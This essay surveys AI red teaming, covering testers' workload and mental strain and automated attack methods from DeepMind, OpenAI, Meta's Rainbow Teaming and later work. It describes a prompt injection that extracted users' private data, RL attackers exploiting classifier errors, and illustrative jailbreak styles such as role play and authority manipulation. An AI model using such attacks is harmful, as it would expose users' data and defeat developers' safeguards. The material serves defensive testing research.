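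Agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks, need longer tests because the harm may appear only after several steps. In one Microsoft operation, testers wrote prompts in a less common language to find the names of a system's internal functions. They then used prompt injection to make the system write a script calling those functions, and running the script gave them users' private data. The attack worked only because the testers, who designed it by hand, understood how the parts of the system fitted together.

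A bigger team could run more such tests, but the number of possibilities grows much faster than any budget. An agent that can choose among ten tools at each of five steps has 100,000 possible sequences for each prompt. Microsoft adds that an agent's behaviour can change with use and with what it keeps in memory, so a test that finds no problems is weaker evidence about the next session. Neither company gives a figure for the extra hours in these accounts.

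Testers also spend time judging outputs and writing reports. To test an image generator for gender bias, Microsoft's team sent it each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. Even after finding a harmful response, the testers didn't know how often the prompt would produce one, why it had worked or which other prompts might work. A flaw in ordinary software is usually easier to reproduce and explain. More staff would finish the labelling and reports sooner, but they wouldn't settle disagreements about what counts as harm, just as extra raters wouldn't have in Anthropic's 2022 study.

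### Causes that would remain

Expertise is harder to buy. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that language models can judge simple matters well, such as whether a response contains explicit sexual content, but are less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction, and the team had to consult specialists in several operations. A rich developer can outbid others for existing specialists, but training new ones takes years. Ahmad and colleagues warn that testers will need to know more as models become more capable. A team that can judge a current model's answers may therefore be unable to judge those of a later model.

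Professional knowledge doesn't always carry over to AI. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. One was developing a therapy chatbot with advice from psychologists. The psychologists' questionnaires were sound, but users often found them confusing or unsatisfying when a chatbot delivered them.

A company can pay for another red-teaming campaign after each change to a model, but it still has to decide when to test, because findings expire as the model changes. Testing early means testing a version that differs more from the final product, while testing late leaves little time for fixes. Eleven of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed said that red teaming began after the software was built, and four said it started just before release, when a serious finding can delay the launch.

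Managers may then prefer that testers find less. One tester recalled a boss hinting that they should let the blue team, the defenders, win. In a government project, six junior testers faced a blue team of 17 senior engineers. Hiring more testers wouldn't help if their employer doesn't want the results. It also wouldn't add much variety if the new testers learned to think like the developers. One interviewee said that testers who know how a model was trained tend to attack it along the same lines, which is a reason to bring in outsiders, as OpenAI does. It's unclear how common any of this is, because the interviewees were mostly young men, more than half had under a year's experience, and the study doesn't cover OpenAI or Microsoft.

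### What the work does to testers

Red teamers spend their time producing material that other people would rather avoid. It is hard to say how badly this affects them. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical research on the subject, and much of the concern comes from studies of content moderators, who review harmful posts for online platforms.

The best figures come from *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024), which covered both groups. In the summer of 2023, the researchers surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or tested AI systems, and interviewed 22. Only nine of those surveyed and seven of those interviewed did red teaming. The researchers later discussed their recommendations in workshops with 14 people, including one volunteer AI tester.

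Some workers described intrusive thoughts, guilt and constant alertness to danger. One red teamer had to read white supremacist blogs to learn how people there talk. The researchers found that the better people were at making a model produce harmful content, the worse they could feel about it. Content moderators have this problem less, since they mostly judge what others have made. Some testers preferred prepared prompts, and one found it reassuring not to have written them.

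The survey results are less alarming than the interviews. Average sleep quality was between fair and good, and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare. But people who spent more hours in a row on harmful content slept worse, with a correlation of 0.43. That accounts for about 18% of the variation in sleep quality and doesn't show that the work caused poor sleep. Most respondents were moderators or labellers, so the result may not apply to red teamers. The red teamers spent a median of 15 hours a week on such content, while most people in the survey spent 30 to 40.

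Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that playing an attacker carries risks of its own. They cite an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a virtual character. The participants knew she wasn't real, yet showed physical signs of stress, even when they communicated with her only by text. The comparison is suggestive, though typing a prompt is quite different from pressing a button to hurt someone. Pendse and colleagues also acknowledge that the people in Anthropic's 2022 study felt positive about their tasks.

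Employers could reduce the burden by paying for shorter shifts, counselling and enough staff to rotate the worst tasks. Most of the companies that Ren and colleagues heard about offered no formal psychological support. Offering it may not be enough. Everyone in Zhang and colleagues' survey had access to professional support, but only five of the nine red teamers had used it. Hiring more testers spreads the exposure over more people but doesn't remove it.

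The burden may fall unevenly between men and women. One woman told Ren and colleagues that her managers had gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. She was one of only two women in the study, so her account shows that this happened in one workplace, but not how common it is.

### Whether programs should support testers or replace them

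OpenAI and Microsoft both want to automate more of this work. Ahmad and colleagues expect automation to save people's time for the most valuable tests and reduce their exposure to harmful content. OpenAI also hopes that more capable models will find more mistakes, which can be used in both training and evaluation. It published an automated method alongside its white paper. Microsoft mainly wants automation to widen coverage. PyRIT can try many kinds of attack and repeat each one often enough to estimate how likely it is to work, which would be tedious by hand.

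Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, accept that automation saves time and money but argue that its purpose should be to make testers better at their work, not to cut spending on them. All four also worked on the AURA study. Their main evidence is the history of content moderation, where platforms adopted automated tools to cut costs and handle more posts. Moderators then had to work faster without better support, and many left or sued. The tools also wrongly flagged harmless posts, which gave moderators more to review.

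The researchers propose that programs write variations on experts' prompts, introduce new testers to disturbing material in stages, and redraw realistic images to make them less distressing to review. Testers would still make the decisions that depend on context. Platforms' automated systems have removed pictures of breastfeeding that broke no rules and missed hate speech during the crisis in Myanmar, and the researchers expect standardised attacks on AI models to have similar blind spots.

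The comparison with moderation fits programs that judge responses better than programs that write attacks. Like a moderation tool, a judging program creates work for people when it wrongly flags responses, whereas a useless attack wastes only some computing time if another program can discard it. The researchers also describe automated attacks as broad and fixed in advance, which isn't true of adaptive attacks that respond to a particular model. They don't test whether their approach finds more failures than full automation would.

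The two sides disagree less than the word "replace" suggests. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that nobody should use tools like PyRIT to remove people from the process. The remaining disagreement is about how to use the time these tools save. A developer can run more tests with the same staff, or give testers more training and harder problems. Content moderation is an example of how easily an employer can choose to increase the volume of work.

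Eleven of the 15 red teamers Ren and colleagues asked had high hopes for automation, but they didn't rely on the available products, which some called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. One team used ChatGPT to rewrite good examples of misinformation in many different ways. One tester doubted that automation could fully protect people from harmful material, because someone has to view and label that material to train the tools.

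## DeepMind's 2022 proposal: one language model tests another

The automation that OpenAI and Microsoft hope for originated at DeepMind. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one language model write test questions for another, so that developers could find failures before users did without paying people to write every test. Programs that provoked chatbots already existed, including one described in *Automatically Exposing Problems with Neural Dialog Models* (2021) that learned from a classifier's output how to trigger unsafe or contradictory replies. But DeepMind's attacker was a general-purpose language model, so a tester could make it test for a new harm by rewriting a sentence of its prompt.

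The target was Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model that DeepMind had turned into a chatbot by giving it a description of a polite assistant and a sample conversation. Gopher is obsolete, and its failure rates don't apply to current models. The basic test design is still in use and still has some of the same weaknesses.

### Attacker, target and classifier

The attacker, also Gopher but with a different prompt, writes a question, and the target replies. A classifier reads both and estimates the probability, r, that the reply is offensive. If r is 0.5 or more, the program records a failure. These steps need no human, so a computer can repeat them as often as the budget allows. The loop uses only the target's replies, not its internal workings, so it can test any model that accepts questions.

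Perez and colleagues tried four ways of writing the questions. Each of the later ones used the successes of an earlier one.

Zero-shot generation means asking a model for something without showing it examples. The researchers gave Gopher the start of a numbered list of questions to ask someone, and Gopher continued the list. They collected 500,000 different questions this way, and the classifier flagged 18,444 of the replies, or 3.7%. Writing a prompt for a new topic usually took only a few minutes.

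In few-shot generation, for each new question, the program added five of the zero-shot questions to the prompt as examples, favouring those that had already worked. The chance of picking a question was proportional to e^(r/T), where r was the classifier's estimate for the reply and T was 0.1. A question with an r of 0.9 was therefore about 3,000 times as likely to be picked as one with an r of 0.1.

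Supervised fine-tuning changes the attacker itself. The researchers trained it on 90% of the zero-shot questions that had worked, roughly 16,600, so that it would write similar questions. They trained for only one pass through the data to keep the questions varied.

RL started from this fine-tuned attacker and let it practise on the target. Each question earned a reward of

−log(1 − r).

The reward is about 0.7 when r is 0.5, 2.3 when r is 0.9 and 4.6 when r is 0.99, so the attacker kept gaining reward by making the classifier more certain. Text without a question mark received a reward of −3.

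An attacker that pursues only this reward can find one question that works and repeat it, a habit called mode collapse. The researchers therefore penalised it for drifting from its starting point, the fine-tuned model. They measured drift with the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every possible next word the same probability and grows as their probabilities move apart. Training minimised

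α × drift penalty + (1 − α) × RL loss,

where the RL loss falls as the attacker earns more reward. A larger α keeps the attacker closer to the fine-tuned model. The researchers tried 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30.

### More failures, less variety

Perez and colleagues compared the methods by the share of replies that the classifier flagged and by how similar the questions were to one another. They measured similarity with Self-BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many word sequences a question shares with others from the same source, so a higher score means less variety. They also counted how many three-word sequences were unique.

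| Source of questions | Replies flagged | Overlap score | Unique three-word sequences | Questions that were themselves offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% | 2.3% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 44.3 | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% | 9.0% |
| RL, α = 0.40 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% | 13.5% |
| RL, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% | 19.5% |
| RL, α = 0.30 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% | 18.9% |
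| Human-written | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% | 35.6% |

The classifier flagged Gopher's replies to the most successful RL attacker more than eleven times as often as its replies to zero-shot questions, but the attacker's questions had twice the overlap score. Most of the variety disappeared when the researchers lowered the drift penalty, α, from 0.40 to 0.35. This change doubled the share of flagged replies and nearly halved the share of unique three-word sequences.

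At an α of 0.30, 78% of the attacker's questions contained the word "invisible". Gopher often answered badly when asked what it would do if nobody could see it, and the attacker had learned to exploit this. Assuming these questions succeeded as often as the rest, they produced about 78% of the flagged replies. A developer who trained the model on those replies would mostly teach it to handle questions about invisibility.

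The same thing happened with much smaller public models. In *No Offense Taken*, Srivastava, Ahuja and Mukku (2023) used an attacker with about 770 million parameters against Facebook's BlenderBot chatbot. Their classifier flagged 1.67% of BlenderBot's replies to zero-shot questions and 68.91% of its replies to their most successful RL attacker. The overlap score rose from 37 to 59, and one sexual word appeared in 83% of that attacker's questions.

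But an attacker can succeed more often without its questions overlapping more. Perez and colleagues also tried a 7-billion-parameter attacker with few-shot prompts that strongly favoured successful examples. The classifier flagged 13.4% of the replies, and the overlap score was 33.7, lower than any in the table. But 36% of the questions were themselves offensive, compared with about 5% of the same model's zero-shot questions. The overlap score only compares wording, so an attacker could become cruder without raising it, as long as it kept varying its phrasing. Two methods from 2024 tried to achieve both success and variety.

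### How the program compared with people

The human-written questions came from the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) describes how Facebook built it by having crowdworkers provoke chatbots. Perez and colleagues put 2,598 of the opening questions to Gopher and found that the RL attacker with the strongest drift penalty had a slightly higher success rate than the crowdworkers and slightly less variety.

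The comparison favours the program. The crowdworkers wrote their questions for other chatbots, as openings to 14-turn conversations, while the RL attacker was trained against Gopher and needed to elicit only one bad reply. The same classifier also supplied the attacker's reward and counted its successes, much as Anthropic graded its RL models with the preference model used to train them. Some of the attacker's gains may therefore have come from replies that the classifier wrongly labelled offensive.

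There is better evidence that people and programs found different failures. According to the classifier, inoffensive questions accounted for about 84% of Gopher's offensive replies in the zero-shot test but only about 26% in the test with human-written questions. Crowdworkers tended to provoke the chatbot by being offensive, whereas the zero-shot questions were mostly small talk.

Perez and colleagues also listed the 100 phrases most strongly associated with offensive replies and found that 37 of them did not appear in the human dataset. They take this as a sign that the program found failures people had missed. But some of those phrases may be specific to Gopher, which the crowdworkers never tested.

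### What the failures were for

The researchers intended the method for both evaluation and alignment. They argued that if no question produced a failure, the developer would have evidence that the target was at low risk on questions of that kind. Zero-shot generation suits this purpose better than a creative human tester because its questions are close to random draws from a known source, namely what the attacker writes after a given prompt. The rule of three therefore roughly applies. If 500,000 questions produced no failures, the failure rate would be below about six in a million, provided the classifier missed nothing. That estimate would apply only to questions from the same source, not to the other questions real users ask.

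When the program does find failures, the developer can try to fix them. In a summary for DeepMind's website, Perez and colleagues list four ways to do this:

- Block phrases that often occur in harmful replies.
- Find offensive text that the model is quoting from its training data, and remove it before training the next version.
- Add an example of good behaviour to the model's prompt.
- Train the model to make its original harmful reply less likely.

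The researchers tested none of these. They traced one offensive joke to the training data, where it appeared 546 times, but didn't remove it and retrain Gopher to see whether the replies improved. The study shows that a program can find candidate failures in bulk, but not how much those failures help with alignment. The researchers also suggested training the attacker and target together, which OpenAI did in 2026 with GPT-Red.

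Outsiders can automate attacks too, and they need only one success. Perez and colleagues argue that developers still have an advantage because they can test before release, without query limits, and with access to the model and its training data.

### The labour inside the classifier

Using a language model allowed the researchers to produce test questions cheaply. At the rates Anthropic paid on Mechanical Turk, half a million hand-written attacks would have cost $750,000 to $950,000, although each of those attacks was a whole conversation rather than a single question. Gopher generated half a million questions for the cost of the computing. RL took more computing, because the researchers had to spread the attacker across 128 machines with Google's specialised chips, but the few-shot results show that a much smaller attacker can also do well.

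DeepMind's classifier learned from an earlier round of red teaming by hand. It was trained on the Facebook dataset, for which crowdworkers held 5,784 conversations with chatbots and marked the replies as safe or unsafe. Three other people then checked the labels. The dataset contains 78,874 messages, about 40% of them offensive.

The classifier also learned a bias from that round of Facebook conversations, in which the human always spoke first and was usually more offensive. When DeepMind used the classifier on the attacker's questions, it labeled 3.5 times as many of them offensive as it did Gopher's replies, partly because the questions came first. Putting "Hello" in front of each question cut the number by a factor of 3.5. The researchers could fix this bias because the result looked odd enough to investigate. A bias that led the classifier to miss failures would be harder to notice, since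 nobody would read the missed replies among hundreds of thousands of others.

#### When no suitable classifier exists

In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) tried to make a version of GPT-3 state falsehoods. To train a classifier to judge its output, they had contractors label 20,000 of GPT-3's own statements as true, false or neither by common knowledge. Two people judged each statement, and they agreed 60.5% of the time. The 40,000 judgements slightly outnumbered the attacks in Anthropic's 2022 study, though judging one sentence takes less work than holding a conversation. Casper, Lin and colleagues then used the classifier to train an attacker by reinforcement learning, and the attacker got GPT-3 to produce text about topics associated with political misinformation.

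As a control, the researchers ran the same attack with a classifier trained on an existing dataset of about 11,500 true and false claims. Measured by that classifier, the attacker raised the share of false statements from 61% to 95%. But when the researchers read the output, they saw no tendency for it to be false. Much of it was toxic text about violent events that made no claim, which the classifier wrongly labelled as false. In another test, they kept GPT-3's statements but took the labels from ChatGPT instead of people, and the attacker again learned to produce text that the classifier mislabelled.

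The evidence for the success with human labels is thin because it rests on the researchers' reading of samples, many of which were barely coherent. The classifier trained on those labels recognised only 44% of the false statements in a validation set. The failures with borrowed and machine-made labels are more convincing. In both cases the attacker did what it was rewarded for, and only people noticed that the reward was wrong.

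Casper and colleagues also question why a developer with a good classifier would need red teaming. The classifier could filter the training data, or block bad replies as the model produces them. This objection is hard to answer if the developer uses the same classifier for testing and filtering, because the filter would block every failure that testing could find and miss the rest. But Xu and colleagues point out that a filter takes extra computing and that anyone using an open model can remove it. A filter that blocks too many harmless replies also makes the chatbot worse. These are reasons to train the model itself to behave better, and the failures found in red teaming can help with that.

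#### Harms that a simple program can detect

For some harms, a few lines of code can replace the classifier. To look for leaked training data, Perez and colleagues searched Gopher's half million replies for runs of 13 words that also appeared in its training text, and found 1,709 replies with a match. They also searched 100,000 replies to a different set of questions for phone numbers, and found them in 3,206. Of the 2,790 different numbers, 479 were in the training data, including those of around 200 helplines.

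The labour savings are most convincing here, since neither the questions nor the first round of judging needs much human work. But people still had to interpret the matches. For example, someone had to notice that Gopher sometimes gave out a suicide helpline in the wrong context. Of the 32 US Social Security numbers that matched the training data, 31 appeared to be fake and one was potentially real.

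### False alarms when failures are rare

A classifier that is right most of the time can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a developer tests a model with 500,000 questions, and the classifier catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies. These error rates are illustrative, not DeepMind's. The share of flags that are false alarms then depends heavily on how often the model fails.

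| True failure rate | Real failures flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45,000 | 22,500 | 67% |
| 1% | 4,500 | 24,750 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 450 | 24,975 | 1.8% |

At a true failure rate of 0.1%, a reviewer has to read about 56 flagged replies to find one real failure, and the classifier has missed another 50 failures. An evaluation that counted the flags would report a failure rate of 5.1%, about 50 times the true rate. If the developer used the flagged replies directly for alignment, it would mostly be training the model to avoid harmless answers, which could lead to over-refusal, where a model declines harmless requests.

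Perez and colleagues recommended that a classifier with many false positives only suggest possible failures, which people or other classifiers would then check. The 18,444 failures they counted are replies that their own classifier flagged, so many could be harmless.

Checking the flags is still cheaper than writing attacks by hand. If one person reads a reply per minute at $20 an hour, the minimum Anthropic paid its reviewers, checking all 25,425 flags in the last row takes about 424 hours and costs roughly $8,500, or $19 for each real failure. If human-written attacks succeed one time in a thousand, each success costs $1,500 to $1,900 at Anthropic's rates. This comparison assumes that both kinds of attack succeed equally often, which favors the program because a skilled person would probably do better than a list of ordinary questions, but the gap is large enough that automation would probably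 still save money.

The reviewers' mistakes are a bigger problem. If reviewers wrongly confirm 2% of the false alarms, they add about 500 harmless replies to the 450 real failures, and more than half of the final list is wrong. Anthropic's reviewers disagreed with one another far more than 2% of the time. Having several people read every reply would multiply the cost.

Newer judges haven't removed the need for this work. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 replies that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. They found 5,205 of them (78%) harmless, even though they counted partial or factually wrong help as harmful. The researchers also tested four other automated judges against the human labels, and these judges did only slightly better on average than a coin flip.

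The replies in that study came from deliberate attacks on four open models, so the 78% doesn't apply to ordinary questions. Some of the attacks also made false alarms more likely by trying up to 10,000 variations of one request and keeping whatever the judge rated most harmful. Extra tries can expose more real failures, but they also give the judge more chances to make a mistake, so an attacker that tries more variations will appear more successful even against a model that never fails.

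## Two 2024 methods for producing varied attacks

Repetitive attacks make poor training data, and reusing them as a test can hide the weaknesses that training didn't fix. Suppose a model has ten weaknesses and an attacker writes 1,000 successful prompts, 950 of which exploit the same weakness. If training on these prompts fixes only that weakness, rerunning them will show a failure rate of about 5%, although nine weaknesses remain.

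DeepMind's most successful attacker lacked variety and kept asking about invisibility. In 2024, two groups tried to produce attacks that were both successful and varied. OpenAI trained an attacker with RL and rewarded it for trying something new. A group mostly from Meta didn't train its attacker and instead used a grid to force variety.

### OpenAI: rewarding an attacker for trying something new

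In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) split the work into two steps. First, a language model lists goals, which are things to make the target do, and writes a success criterion for each. Each criterion is a yes-or-no question that another model can answer, such as whether a reply urges the user to exercise daily. Second, reinforcement learning trains an attacker to reach these goals.

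Separate criteria let the researchers test for prompt injection, which a single classifier can't judge. For example, advice to exercise is a fine answer to a health question, but a failure if the user asked about something else and the advice came from an instruction hidden in a web page.

Producing the goals took little new human work. For prompt injection, the researchers wrote a few examples and had GPT-4 Turbo produce many more. For unsafe content, a model extracted goals from 5,654 existing examples in Anthropic's red-teaming data. Collecting that many attacks at the rates Anthropic paid on Mechanical Turk would have cost roughly $8,500 to $10,700.

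The attacker makes several attempts at each goal, five in training and ten in testing. After each one, the program reports whether it worked and asks for a different one. Each attempt earns

reward = success × closeness × difference × brevity.

Success is the judging model's probability that the reply meets the goal's criterion. For unsafe content, the researchers averaged this with a score from OpenAI's moderation classifier. Closeness compares only the first attempt with a sample attack for the same goal, which discourages the attacker from using one prompt for everything. Difference applies from the second attempt onwards. Brevity is included because the attacker could otherwise make its attempts look more varied by adding arbitrary text.

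Multiplying the terms stops the attacker from neglecting one of them. Suppose an attack that always works but nearly repeats an earlier one scores 1.0 for success and 0.1 for difference, while a less reliable but more original attack scores 0.5 for each. Adding the scores would rank the near-repeat higher, by 1.1 to 1.0, but multiplying them ranks the more original attack higher, by 0.25 to 0.1.

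To measure difference, the program turns each attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. It then removes the part of the embedding that describes the goal, so that what is left mostly reflects style and tactics. If sₜ is the remainder for attempt t, the difference score for attempt T is

1 − the highest similarity between s_T and any earlier sₜ,

before some rescaling. Similarity is 1 when two remainders point in the same direction. An attempt whose closest predecessor has a similarity of 0.8 therefore scores 0.2.

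Beutel and colleagues attacked GPT-4 Turbo with an attacker model about the size of GPT-3.5. One of their baselines was "curiosity", an earlier RL method that penalises attacks resembling those in recent batches. The table gives their results for unsafe content, averaged over ten attempts per goal and, for the trained attackers, over three training runs. Higher diversity scores mean more variety.

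| Attacker | Success rate | Overall diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only, no RL | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Plain RL, as at DeepMind | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| RL with curiosity | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| OpenAI, without the difference reward | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| OpenAI, rewarded for overall difference | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| OpenAI, rewarded for difference in style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

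The full method's success rate was 17 percentage points lower than plain RL's, but its style diversity was almost ten times as high. This is a good trade for training data, since failed attacks are easy to discard. However, the results varied a lot between runs, and curiosity's success rate had a margin of 42 points either way.

The goals influenced the attacks less than the design suggests. When Beutel and colleagues graded the unsafe-content attacks by each goal's own criterion, the attacker without the difference reward succeeded 15% of the time, and the two with it succeeded only 3% of the time. The attackers had mostly learned to provoke any reply that the moderation classifier would flag, whatever the goal. The same classifier produced the success rates in the table, so some of those successes may be classifier errors, as the researchers acknowledge.

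The prompt-injection results are more convincing on this point because an attack could succeed only by meeting the goal's criterion. The full method succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 2% for prompting alone, and overall diversity fell only from 0.23 to 0.20. However, the model that judged these successes had also supplied the reward.

### Rainbow Teaming: filling a grid

In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) decided in advance what kinds of variety they wanted. They made a grid of ten harm categories by ten attack styles, then searched for the best prompt for each of the 100 cells. The approach comes from quality-diversity search, a branch of evolutionary computing that keeps the best solution of each kind instead of the best one overall.

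A section of such a grid might look like this partway through a search. The category names come from the researchers, but the entries are made up.

| | Role play | Misspellings | Authority manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | Scam request set in a play: full answer | Scam request with garbled words: refused | Scam request from a supposed bank official: partial answer |
| Cybercrime and hacking | Hacking request from a fictional spy: full answer | Empty | Hacking request from a supposed police officer: refused |
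| Guns and illegal weapons | Weapon request from a film character: refused | Weapon request with garbled words: partial answer | Empty |

The program picks an existing prompt at random, such as the fictional spy prompt. It also picks a cell to improve, usually one whose current prompt works badly, such as the cell for misspelled scam requests. A language model called the mutator rewrites the spy prompt to ask for a scam, then rewrites it again with misspellings. The program discards the result if its wording is too close to the original's, which happened to about 24% of rewrites. Otherwise, the target model answers it, and a judge model compares this answer with the refusal that the cell's current prompt produced. The program then keeps whichever prompt produced the more harmful answer in that cell.

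Prompts that succeed in one category thus become starting points for attacks in others. Samvelyan and colleagues found that this worked better than writing new prompts for each cell from scratch or improving each cell's prompt separately.

The judge compares answers because scoring them one at a time proved unreliable. When a score from Meta's Llama Guard decided which prompt to keep, the prompts became more effective according to Llama Guard but less effective according to GPT-4. The search was apparently exploiting Llama Guard's mistakes.

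After 2,000 rounds, GPT-4 judged about 92% of the prompts successful against the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 98% against Mistral 7B, another open model. These rates are the share of cells that held a working prompt at the end, after the search had tried an average of at least 320 candidates per cell (at least 16 per round). They can't be compared with OpenAI's rates, which count every attempt.

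Attacks succeeded much less often when the researchers asked for 100 specific harmful behaviours instead of broad categories. Of 1,000 prompts with four tries each, 66 worked according to Llama Guard and eight according to the benchmark's own classifier.

A grid built against one model can also be a poor test of another. Prompts found by attacking Llama 2 worked on Mistral 7B 64% of the time, but prompts found by attacking Mistral 7B worked on Llama 2 only 1% of the time. Testing Llama 2 with only the Mistral prompts would therefore have made it look much safer than it was.

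Rainbow Teaming doesn't need people to write individual attacks, but people still chose the categories and wrote sample rewrites for each attack style. Each run used 14,000 batches of model calls to produce 100 prompts, and typically took about two days on a cluster of Nvidia A100 chips. Anthropic's crowdworkers had produced 100 successful attacks for about $400 to $500 in wages, although against weaker models. The researchers point out that a developer can also keep prompts from earlier in the search, which could increase the yield tenfold.

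### What training on the attacks changed

Samvelyan and colleagues also tested whether their attacks were useful for alignment, a use that Perez and colleagues had only proposed. They filled 15 grids with attacks on the smallest Llama 2 chat model. A larger Llama 2 model wrote safe refusals to the 1,200 prompts in 12 of the grids, and the researchers trained the small model to give those refusals. They kept the other three grids for testing.

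| Attacks | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| 300 held-out prompts, judged by GPT-4 | 92% | 0.3% |
| The same prompts, judged by Llama Guard | 95% | 0.7% |
| PAIR, judged by Llama Guard | 14% | 0% |
| A new Rainbow Teaming search, judged by GPT-4 | 92% | 39% |

The near-perfect result on held-out prompts is the least informative, because those prompts came from the same search, against the same model and in the same ten styles, as the training data. PAIR is a different method, in which a language model repeatedly revises a prompt for one particular request. Its success rate fell to zero, which is better evidence that the robustness generalised, although PAIR had rarely succeeded even before the training.

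The new search, which adapted to the retrained model, found working prompts for 39% of the cells. The 1,200 training prompts had therefore not covered all the model's weaknesses, even within the same categories. The fall from 92% to 39% is still a large improvement for data that needed no human labelling. Samvelyan and colleagues expect further rounds of attack and training to lower the figure more, but they didn't run any.

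The model lost little of its general ability. Its score on a test of school mathematics fell from 22.4% to 21.9%, and on a broad test of knowledge from 41.2% to 40.5%. A reward model's average rating of its helpfulness fell from 0.518 to 0.513. The researchers attribute the declines to training on attacks alone and think adding ordinary helpful conversations would probably prevent them. Anthropic had mixed the two kinds of data in 2022 for a similar reason.

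None of these tests measures over-refusal directly. A model could answer mathematics questions as well as before and still start refusing to explain how to kill a computer process because the request contains the word "kill". An older set of standing instructions that stressed safety had cut Rainbow Teaming's success rate against Llama 2 to 51%, but it also made the model refuse some harmless questions that looked unsafe. Samvelyan and colleagues don't report checking the retrained model for over-refusal.

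In *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) report that training a model on failures found by their automated method made it safer without making it overly cautious about safe requests. Training on generated attacks therefore doesn't always cause over-refusal, but developers have to test for it with harmless requests that sound dangerous.

### What researchers improved in 2025 and 2026

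Rainbow Teaming discards a good prompt whenever it finds a better one for the same cell. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) keeps every prompt that scores above a threshold. It also scores each prompt separately instead of comparing prompts in pairs, which is faster when a cell holds many. Against Ministral-8B, a small open model, it produced an average of 10,418 prompts, compared with 100 from the paper's version of Rainbow Teaming. It ran for 6.6 hours instead of 2.5, but still produced about 1,570 prompts an hour versus 41.

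The paper's abstract gives success rates of 95.55% and 54.36% alongside these counts. The 95.55% is for a version that keeps only the best prompt in each cell. The full collection's rate on the same dataset was 87.39%, still far better than the baseline. The baseline may have been weak, though, because it used a mutator with 3 billion parameters and ran for 1,000 rounds, whereas Samvelyan and colleagues had used 70 billion parameters and 2,000 rounds.

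RainbowPlus did much worse against some newer commercial models. In a test on 400 harmful requests, with ten rewrites generated for each, it succeeded on 29% of the requests against GPT-4o Mini and 6% against GPT-4.1 Nano. A competing method, AutoDAN-Turbo, succeeded on 20.5% against GPT-4.1 Nano. Many of the higher success rates in this literature come from tests on small open models.

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested how many weaknesses an automated search can find with a limited number of queries. Their program evolves prompts for six kinds of failure, including leaking data and misusing tools, and has to meet minimum levels of variety and coverage. It found 47 weaknesses that experts confirmed in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. With the same query limit, an earlier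 automated method found 23, fixed templates found 18 and three human experts found 12.

The researchers also removed the constraints one at a time:

| Version of the search | Weaknesses found | Kinds of failure covered |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 47 | 6 of 6 |
| No minimum variety | 39 | 4 of 6 |
| No minimum coverage | 44 | 2 of 6 |

Without the coverage requirement, the number of successful attacks barely changed, but the search missed four of the six kinds of failure. An evaluation that reported only that number would not have revealed this. The totals also depend on a generous definition of what counts as a weakness. One example the researchers describe as a data leak consisted of realistic but invented personal details.

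OpenAI's attacker learned to pursue the same general types of goals as those in its tests. A general-purpose attacker should be able to take a new goal in plain language and attack without further training. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, tried to build one at Nvidia from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. For each goal, a much larger model wrote specific examples, ways to disguise the request and a scoring guide. The team then trained the attacker on these with reinforcement learning, giving it a reward of 1 for a success, 0 for a failure and −0.2 for output in the wrong format.

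On the goals it had trained on, the best attacker succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 34% for the same model before training. On new goals, it succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 21% before training, and another version reached 38%. Part of the gap between familiar and new goals comes from the judging, because a language model graded the familiar ones while fixed programs graded the new ones. Somebody also has to check that the larger model doesn't change a goal while elaborating on it. This happened on some new goals, and every attacker scored zero because the attacks pursued the changed goal while the grader tested for the original.

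Successful attacks from the trained model were slightly less diverse on average than those from the untrained model. Padmakumar and colleagues then added a reward for diversity, which sometimes increased both variety and success on new goals, but it also made training unstable, and some runs collapsed. Beutel and colleagues had also seen large differences between runs, so the problem has persisted with newer models.

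### Different wording or different weaknesses

All of these results depend on diversity scores, which may only reflect differences in wording. A developer wants attacks that expose different weaknesses, and two prompts can share almost no words but exploit the same weakness.

The studies themselves provide good evidence for this objection. Curiosity scored four times as high as plain RL on both of OpenAI's diversity measures, yet Beutel and colleagues found its attacks "fairly uniform to the human eye". *DiveR-CT* (2024) adds that rewarding attacks for differing in meaning from past ones can encourage variety at first but works less well as training continues.

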